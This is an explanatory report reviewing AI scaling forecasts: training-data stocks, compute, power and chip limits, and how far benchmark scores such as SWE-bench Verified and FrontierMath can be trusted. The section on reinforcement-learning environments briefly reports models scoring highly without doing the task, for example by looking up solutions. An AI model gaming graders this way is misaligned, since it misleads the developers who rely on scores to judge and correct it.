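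The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4, released in April 2026, on more than 32 trillion, according to Kili Technology, which sells data services. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) puts that model's training data at 15.5 trillion tokens. The company then trained the next version, Kimi K2.5, on about 15 trillion additional tokens of text and images, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

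These datasets are roughly twice the size of Llama 3's two years earlier. The disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than the simplified forecast above, which gives 75 trillion tokens for 2026. But larger datasets may exist that haven't been disclosed. According to DeepSeek, its V4-Pro model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, which puts its initial training at about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute in the largest training runs of 2025.

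Overtraining is also harder to define for models built like this. V4-Pro was trained on about 650 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time, which would count as 33x overtraining. If all its parameters are counted, it was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is the compute-optimal ratio. DeepMind's researchers worked out that ratio for *dense* models, which use every parameter for every token, so neither calculation is clearly right.

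Training compute gives a rough idea of how much text the leading companies need. A compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens. With 5x overtraining it uses 41 trillion, and with 100x it uses 183 trillion, which is still below Epoch's central estimate of the stock. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. It therefore seems unlikely that heavy overtraining had used up the stock by 2025, as in Epoch's most extreme scenario, although a company with a much larger training run could have come closer.

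Website owners have meanwhile restricted access to some of the text. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that among the best and most widely used web sources, the share of tokens closed to AI companies' crawlers rose from less than 3% in 2023 to 20–33% in 2024, as Nature reported. Under the simplified forecast, losing a third of the whole stock would bring the shortage forward by only about half a year. But the restrictions apply mainly to the best text, so the real effect could be larger.

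Scarce data may have begun to matter before anyone ran out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of text were already reducing the gains from larger training runs. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* calls initial training on text "already saturating" and cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a larger model that felt like a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been. Mechanize, which Besiroglu co-leads, sells training tasks, so it benefits if AI companies believe text is no longer enough. Neither essay includes an experiment that separates the effect of scarce text from other causes.

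Progress did not slow overall. Epoch AI found that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, the extra stage of training that Josh You's essay discussed. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research company SemiAnalysis, attributed major gains to AI companies using more compute for reinforcement learning.

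Developers also used the other alternatives that Epoch listed. Moonshot generated many examples of models using software tools, and chose a training method so that its model would learn more from each token. It trained its next model on text and images together from an early stage, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that this improved the model's handling of both. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and used them to teach its final one. This fits Epoch's prediction that developers would find other ways to continue, but it does not show that these methods can completely replace human text.

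Reinforcement learning has created a new kind of data shortage. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a 2026 *Gradient Updates* essay on reinforcement learning environments. An *environment* is a setting where a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task also needs a grader, usually automatic, to check whether the model succeeded.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. That is a large sum for data, but much less than the $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026.

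The people interviewed worried more about quality than price. Models often get a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. A task is also useless for training if the model always fails or always succeeds, because training works by comparing better and worse attempts. Several people wanted models to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. Mechanize estimated that AI companies spend about $2,400 on compute for each task, so a cheap, badly designed task can waste more money in compute than the task itself cost.

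Epoch AI still treats it as an open question whether scarce data will limit current trends. *AI in 2030* concluded that developers could probably overcome a data shortage, but in January 2026 Epoch was looking for a funder for a three-month study of the question, including the role of synthetic data and reinforcement learning environments.

### Whether scarce data would slow AI that does AI research

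Some forecasts of very fast progress depend on AI taking over AI research. They describe a *software-only singularity*, a runaway speed-up in which AI keeps improving AI software without much more hardware. Sceptics reply that AI has improved by using ever more data, and that data can't grow fast enough to support such a speed-up.

Forethought answers that these forecasts extend a trend in software efficiency, which means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments, so more experiments do not require more text. If AI researchers then invented a way for models to learn from as few examples as people need, most of the remaining shortage would disappear.

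The essay accepts that two other problems would slow the process. First, companies now improve their data by selecting the best human writing and paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which is harder. Second, AI would invent techniques that nobody has written about. Current models understand established techniques partly because millions of explanations and programs show how to use them, and a few new papers could not adequately replace those.

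According to the essay, these problems are unlikely to make the process take more than twice as long, and they would not stop it from accelerating. This conclusion depends on every stage being slowed by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so the process still accelerates. But if the improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and the process would not accelerate. The essay gives reasons to expect a constant proportional delay, but there is no record of AI improving itself beyond human level to test them against.

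Forethought is also less confident about the period before the speed-up, and concedes that scarce data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but far less material that shows how good researchers decide which ideas to pursue. If skills learnt through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly to new tasks, companies may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

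## Whether power, chips and construction times will slow the growth of compute

Besides more text, a larger training run needs more chips, more electricity and buildings to house the chips, all of which suppliers may take years to provide. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch's most detailed study of these limits, concluded in August 2024 that compute could keep growing at its usual rate until the end of the decade. Two reports from 2025 extend the same trends, but a newsletter essay from that year argues that growth will soon slow because each new round of expansion takes longer to build than the last.

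### The largest training run possible in 2030

Epoch AI started from the trend in training compute, which had been growing about 4x a year. The largest runs of mid-2024 had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶). That is 10,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, about as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

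The researchers then estimated the largest training run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow in 2030. The last column converts the estimated ranges into yearly growth from the 2024 level.

| Bottleneck | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.7x to 5.8x |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 3.5x to 6.8x |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.3x to 12.6x |
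| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 6.3x to 11.2x |

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is within the first three ranges and below the fourth, so Epoch judged it likely to be feasible. Even at the bottom of the range for power, compute would grow 2.7x a year.

The researchers used "feasible" to mean that suppliers could provide what such a run needs. They did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for the run, whose computing cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But they thought it at least plausible that companies would, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year and AI that could do even a fraction of their work would be worth trillions.

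### Why power runs short first

To estimate how much power the 2030 run would need, the researchers scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts at its peak, or about 1,700 watts with its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment:

16,000 × 1,700 watts ≈ 27 megawatts (MW)

The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected three changes to reduce the power needed for it:

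- Chips had been getting about 1.28x more efficient each year, which adds up to about 4x by 2030.
- Developers were starting to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This makes each calculation less precise but about 2x as power-efficient.
- Training runs had been getting about 20% longer each year, or 3x longer by 2030. A longer run uses the same energy but spreads it over more time, so it needs less power at any moment.

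Together these give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so the estimate is:

5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 MW ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 gigawatts (GW)

US data centres together used about 20 GW on average in 2024, and the most power-hungry factories, such as aluminium smelters, each use around 1 GW.

The assumption about longer runs looks weak. It implies that the 2030 run would last about seven months, compared with 72 days for Llama's training. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cited reports that training runs had settled at around two months. A competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake a developer that trains for too long. If the 2030 run lasted only 72 days, it would need about 17 GW.

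Epoch's 2024 report estimated that a single site could have 1–5 GW of power by 2030. To get more, a developer would have to train one model at several sites. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take up 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might control a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 GW.

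That central estimate is only slightly more than the 6 GW the run would need, but less than half of what it would need if it lasted 72 days. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimate the available power at 2 to 45 GW.

Distance between the sites should cause little delay, because chips at different sites can work separately on parts of the same batch of data and exchange results only when the batch is finished. The researchers calculated that signals would take about 110 milliseconds for each exchange, even on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. Google had reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

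Power sets the lowest limit, but the researchers thought it would be easier to expand than chip production. Paying for new gas power plants would add about 20% to the cost of the chips at 2024 prices, and about 40% by 2030. The United States had also built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010.

Connecting new power plants to the grid could take longer than building them. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and projects waited about five years on average for a connection. Epoch therefore left any exceptional building programme out of its forecast.

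### Chips, data and latency

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips. If one developer could obtain at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Nvidia expected to ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024.

The main limits on chip production were memory and packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of one of its advanced production lines to make 2 million H100s. But each processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, and a special packaging process joins the two. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024, and the memory was almost sold out until 2026.

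Epoch expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, a single developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for one training run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Public text alone would not be enough for the target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which needs about 820 trillion tokens. The report estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens of text, before the adjustments that give the effective stock of 300 trillion described earlier. Even 500 trillion tokens would support only about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP of compute-optimal training. The remaining tokens would have to come from images, video or synthetic data.

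Epoch's central guess was that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, but the evidence ranged from 2 to 290. The researchers called this conversion extremely rough, and its uncertainty helps explain why the range for data is by far the widest. They left synthetic data out of their estimate. They thought that if it worked, producing it might take about as much compute as the training itself.

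The *latency wall* limits how fast a model can be trained. Training adjusts the model after every batch of text, so the batches have to be processed one after another. Within a batch, the calculations pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Adding chips can't reduce the time each batch takes below a certain minimum, because the chips have to exchange results at every layer.

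Epoch estimated that minimum at about 400 microseconds per layer in a very large cluster. A model with 1,000 layers would then spend at least 0.4 seconds on each batch, so it could process about 59 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, the size rumoured for GPT-4, it would train on 3.5 quadrillion tokens, which corresponds to about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP of compute-optimal training. This is near the bottom of Epoch's range for the latency limit, but still about 20 times the 2030 target. Larger batches or better connections between chips would raise the limit.

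### Two reports that extend the trend

In August 2025 Epoch and EPRI, the research institute for the electricity industry, published a forecast of the power that AI would need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the power for one leading training run at 100–150 MW in 2025, up from 22 MW for GPT-4. The forecast rests on a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

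Epoch AI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2x a year, while energy efficiency improved by 33–52% a year and training runs got 10–20% longer each year. Power demand would then grow between 2.3x a year (4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20)) and 2.9x a year (4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10)), compared with a historical trend of 2.2x. Epoch AI concluded that the largest runs would probably draw 4–16 GW by 2030.

The 2024 estimate of 6 GW falls within that range but does not independently confirm it, since both calculations assume that compute will keep growing at about the same rate. Epoch noted that the new forecast did not model supply limits in detail, and that the higher figures might not be achievable by 2030.

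The report projects that US data centres for AI could grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, compared with the 30 GW Epoch had assumed in its earlier calculation. If one developer could still use 26% of the total, it would have about 13 GW for a single run.

*AI in 2030*, a broader report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examines what would happen if existing trends continued, and finds no single convincing reason why they should stop. The largest training run of 2030 would then use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. It would draw about 10 GW, and the hardware would cost around $200 billion.

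The researchers considered investment the largest uncertainty. They expected companies' existing plans to keep compute on trend until about 2028, after which investors would need evidence that AI could do a meaningful share of remote work. AI developers' revenue was growing about 3x a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that growth continued.

However, training compute can't grow at this rate for long. The report projects that compute for the largest training runs will grow 4–5x a year, while the world's total AI computing power will grow only 2.3x a year. Runs could grow faster than the total because a leading run was using only about 2.5% of it. If runs don't get longer, that share roughly doubles every year, reaching 80% in five years. Around 2030, growth in the largest runs would therefore have to slow to the pace of chip production.

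All three reports raise the expectations of readers who thought physical shortages would soon stop the growth of compute. They do less to raise the expectations of people who expected AI to speed up sharply, because they project a growth rate that developers had already kept up for years.

### The argument that construction times will slow growth

The 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. One of its authors, Yafah Edelman, began the research before joining Epoch, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI.

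The argument begins with how investors behave. Expanding compute a thousandfold would cost far more than they could afford to lose, so they prefer to expand about tenfold, see what it earns and then decide whether to continue. (GATE, an Epoch economic model, suggests that it would be best to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but the essay calls this result dubious.) Each decision then has to wait for the previous expansion to come into use. This *lead time* gets longer as projects get larger:

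| Main constraint | One company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

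Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years. As a rule, the authors add about a year for every tenfold increase.

Construction times vary a great deal between projects. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while the estimated lead time for Meta's much larger Hyperion site was four to five years.

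The essay applies the rule to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. That stock was growing about 2.2x a year. This rate is based on just two estimates of the company's spending: $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. According to the essay, longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

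The first date is easy to reproduce. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion, or about 67x, takes 5.3 years at 2.2x a year, so growth starting in mid-2025 reaches $1 trillion in late 2030. A 67x increase is 1.8 tenfold increases, so the rule adds 1.8 years to the lead time. But simply adding 1.8 years to late 2030 gives 2032, not 2035.

The authors explain only that the delays accumulate. Their date makes sense if every step of growth has to wait for the extra lead time at that scale. Growth of 2.2x adds about a third of a year to the lead time, so each step takes longer than the last:

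| Value of compute | Years on the old trend | Extra years | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion to $33 billion | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| $33 billion to $73 billion | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $73 billion to $160 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| $160 billion to $351 billion | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| $351 billion to $773 billion | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| $773 billion to $1 trillion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **5.3** | **4.9** | **10.2** |

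Ten years from mid-2025 is 2035. Over the whole period compute would grow about 1.5x a year instead of 2.2x.

The result depends on whether investors wait. If a company starts its next data centre while the last one is still under construction, longer lead times push the date back by 1.8 years, but the delays don't accumulate. Most of the predicted slowdown therefore comes from an assumption about investors' caution, which can't be tested against the table of construction times.

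The authors wrote that better benchmarks, or better ways to predict what AI will earn, could let investors commit money before they see results. They added that companies can build faster when they need to, as xAI did, or apply for permits before they have funding. A government could speed things up with a huge programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and robots might eventually do some of the construction. Even so, the authors did not expect these measures to prevent a slowdown.

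They were less sure of its size. They thought the lead time might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, which doesn't match the one-year rule they had used until then. Under the calculation above, 8 months per tenfold increase moves the trillion-dollar date to early 2034, and 4 months moves it to mid-2032.

The forecast is also about a company's total compute rather than its largest training run. A company could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of its chips to training. Still, the essay gives a more direct reason to doubt that OpenAI's compute will stay on trend until 2030 than anything in the three reports.

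### Growth of chips and data centres up to late 2026

The supply of AI chips has grown roughly as Epoch AI projected in 2024. In its first report, Epoch assumed that production would rise by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so new computing power would grow between 1.9x and 2.9x a year. According to the October 2026 analysis, the actual rate since 2024 was about 2.5x. Epoch saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

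Growth in the total stock of computing power has also slowed. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the stock's doubling time at seven months, or 3.3x a year. By November, Epoch AI reported growth of 2.6x over a year. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but a slowdown would be natural after the surge of 2023, when sales of new computing power grew about 6x. That surge ended before the essay on lead times appeared, so the slowdown is weak evidence for the essay's argument.

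Even at the slower growth rate of 2.6x a year, the world would have enough chips for the 2030 training run ahead of time. It had over 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and would pass 100 million, the supply Epoch thought necessary, by about the start of 2028.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks individual sites, and by September 2026 it covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The record for electrical power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3x a year, which is near the low end of the growth in demand that Epoch and EPRI forecast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site rose faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

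One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. If the record for site capacity kept doubling every ten months from that level, it would reach 6 GW in about two years. That trend covers only a short period, though. Companies also use these sites to run experiments and finished models, so a 6 GW site would not necessarily mean a 6 GW training run.

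The leading developers have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, was rising 4x a year in late 2026. They have room to do this because other companies own or use much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of it in 2025, and that adding Google's and Meta's AI labs probably still left the total under half.

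The three companies can't keep increasing their share of the industry's compute indefinitely either. If they used 25% of the total and their use kept growing 4x a year while the total grew 2.5x, they would need all of it within about three years. After that, they could expand only as fast as the industry produced chips. Epoch made the same point in May 2026, when the industry's capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion.

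Serving customers and training models compete for the same chips. In the newsletter essay *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better efficiency has since helped. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6x.

Little sign of the slowdown that the lead-time essay predicted has appeared so far, but it is too early to reject the forecast. In the reconstruction above, OpenAI would be only about eight months behind the old trend by early 2028. Most of the delay comes after that, when companies would be paying for new chip factories.

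### Leading models that use less compute than expected

Training runs are harder to follow than data centres, because most developers keep the size of their runs secret. The largest run in Epoch's public figures is the one for Grok 4, which xAI trained in 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was ahead of the 2024 report's trend, which was at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. By August 2026 the trend had reached 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

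Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend line for that August is eight times higher. Kaplan (2026) disclosed the Claude figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for judging when to slow AI development. Some of these models set new records for capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

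The comparison is inexact because Epoch's trend follows the largest runs, while a statement about "most" models leaves out the most expensive ones. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov argued that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could well have used more compute. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the low figure, since Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes it.

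Kaplan's figure weakens the inference from more compute to more capable AI, on which *AI in 2030* depends, but it doesn't affect whether suppliers could support a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The report states that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress" and treats better algorithms as important mainly because they let developers use more compute. It bases its forecasts of AI capabilities on that view. It acknowledges that this is a key uncertainty, and that AI could improve faster than predicted if compute is not a bottleneck.

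Kaplan similarly thought that algorithms had improved so quickly that the size of a training run was no longer a good enough guide to a model's ability. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, attributes perhaps 60–80% of recent AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more data.

Kaplan's data also show that how well a model predicts text after its initial training can be a poor guide to its overall capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text at that stage, Radar Digital reported. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, because reinforcement learning had improved them by different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. These comparisons leave out the compute used for reinforcement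 learning, so they don't show that compute as a whole matters less.

If the size of the largest training run matters less, a shortage of power or chips for giant runs would slow AI less than a reader of the 2024 report might fear. Epoch's evidence that such runs are possible would also give less reason to expect rapid progress. A forecast based only on training compute would have missed much of the improvement in 2026.

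McCandlish said that compute remained an important foundation of AI research, and that AI's growing role in that research could speed up progress even without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also pointed out that laws that apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP could miss powerful models. Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

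Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and labour includes work done by AI. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula gives a rough idea of how slower compute growth would affect software progress. If labour stayed the same and research compute grew 2.2x a year, the pace of software progress would rise by 43% a year. At 1.5x, the average rate in the reconstruction of the lead-time essay, it would rise by 20%. The essay's forecast was about a company's total compute, which includes the chips it uses for experiments, so Kaplan's figure does little to weaken that part of its argument.

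## What benchmark scores do and do not show

If the size of a training run is no longer a good guide to what a model can do, forecasters have to rely more on test scores. Epoch runs many benchmarks and owns some of them. It has also published reviews of what particular scores mean, several of which tempered claims about AI at the time. But a faulty test can understate AI's abilities as easily as overstate them, so doubts about a score are not always a reason to expect slower progress.

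### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. Its 500 tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. Each task pairs one of these reports, called an *issue*, with the fix that the project accepted. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem.

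A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees: those that failed because of the fault and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) rated the benchmark among the best public tests of AI coding agents, but found that most of its tasks were small. Software developers who checked the tasks before release estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. These estimates may be too low. METR had engineers try four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to settle the question.

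The benchmark is narrow in other ways. It covers 12 projects, all written in Python, and nearly half of the tasks come from one of them, Django, a tool for building websites. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

When the review came out, OpenAI's Kevin Weil was predicting that AI would largely automate coding that year. Brand and Denain replied, in effect, that even a perfect score would show only that AI could make small and medium repairs to Python code. Engineers would still have to design systems and build new features.

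Brand and Denain also estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were invalid, which they considered relatively low. The five best entries on the public leaderboard had all failed the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too strict. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 were invalid (85 × 14 ÷ 40), or 6% of the benchmark. The estimate rose to 10% if tasks that only one or two entries had solved were invalid at the same rate.

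### Outside checks by METR and OpenAI

Code that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. In 2026 METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 fixes written by AI. The fixes came from Epoch's runs of five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. On average, the approval rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

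Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim to have found a limit on what AI can do, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. Approval rates also seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had held the record.

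In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it. One of the two reasons given in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is that many of the tests were unfair. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One task's tests accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue.

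That share of the 138 tasks comes to 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch's estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Scores were already close to 84%, so slow progress was poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

The other reason is *contamination*, which means that models had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required adding an option called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly request, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions.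 Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire a test on which Anthropic's models had usually led. But its evidence also counts against its own models, and Brand and Denain had already warned that the risk of contamination was high. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

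### How settings change a score

Two organisations can test the same model on the same benchmark and publish very different scores. The main reason is the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and see the results. According to *Why benchmarking is hard*, a signed essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain had found a larger gap for a version of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 33% with Epoch's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models could not use Epoch's tools properly and failed tasks for that reason alone.

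The wording of the question matters less for recent models. The essay's example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. With different prompts and settings, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but chance could explain the difference. For a model that gets 77% right, the 95% margin of error on a single run is:

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points

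Models whose developers release them publicly are also harder to test, because many companies host copies of them and some do it badly. In the essay's tests of various hosts, some returned error messages or cut answers short. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should think, so "low" and "high" effort gave the same result. The problems were worst with new models, which is difficult for Epoch because people want scores for those straight away.

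Almost all of these faults lower scores. In February 2026 Epoch AI retested the most important models with better tools, better-prepared software environments and higher limits on how much text they could process, and reported that performance improved significantly. The models had not changed, so a graph joining old scores to new ones would have shown progress that never happened. Epoch's default graph leaves out the old scores.

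Developers have an incentive to look for the settings that suit their model best. For the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the highest score the model reached on each test at any level of effort, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test released that March, with OpenAI's own scaffold, which carried the model's reasoning over from one step to the next. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it scored 62.7% with the test's standard scaffold. That lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, though the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do with a good scaffold.

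### FrontierMath and its hidden sponsor

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because models had nearly mastered the older mathematics tests. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems and kept them unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The first three difficulty tiers run from undergraduate to advanced graduate work, and Epoch later added a fourth with research-level problems.

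The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which makes them "guessproof", as Slashdot's *AI Systems Solve Just 2% of Advanced Maths Problems in New Benchmark* (2024) put it. A model can think at length and run calculations before submitting a short program that produces its answer. A computer can check that answer automatically but does not check the reasoning.

When FrontierMath launched, leading models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved less than 2% of its problems, although they scored above 90% on earlier tests, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*. Scientific American later wrote that this showed such models "lacked the ability to reason". The result supports only the weaker claim that they could not finish these particular problems. A month after the launch, OpenAI announced that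 its new model o3 had solved 25%.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions apart from a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but needed written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's consent to reveal the company's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not mention the company's ownership or access.

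*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that in January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been properly informed. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 manipulative and asked whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use them for training. Under such an agreement, a company could still test many versions of a model on the problems and keep the best one.

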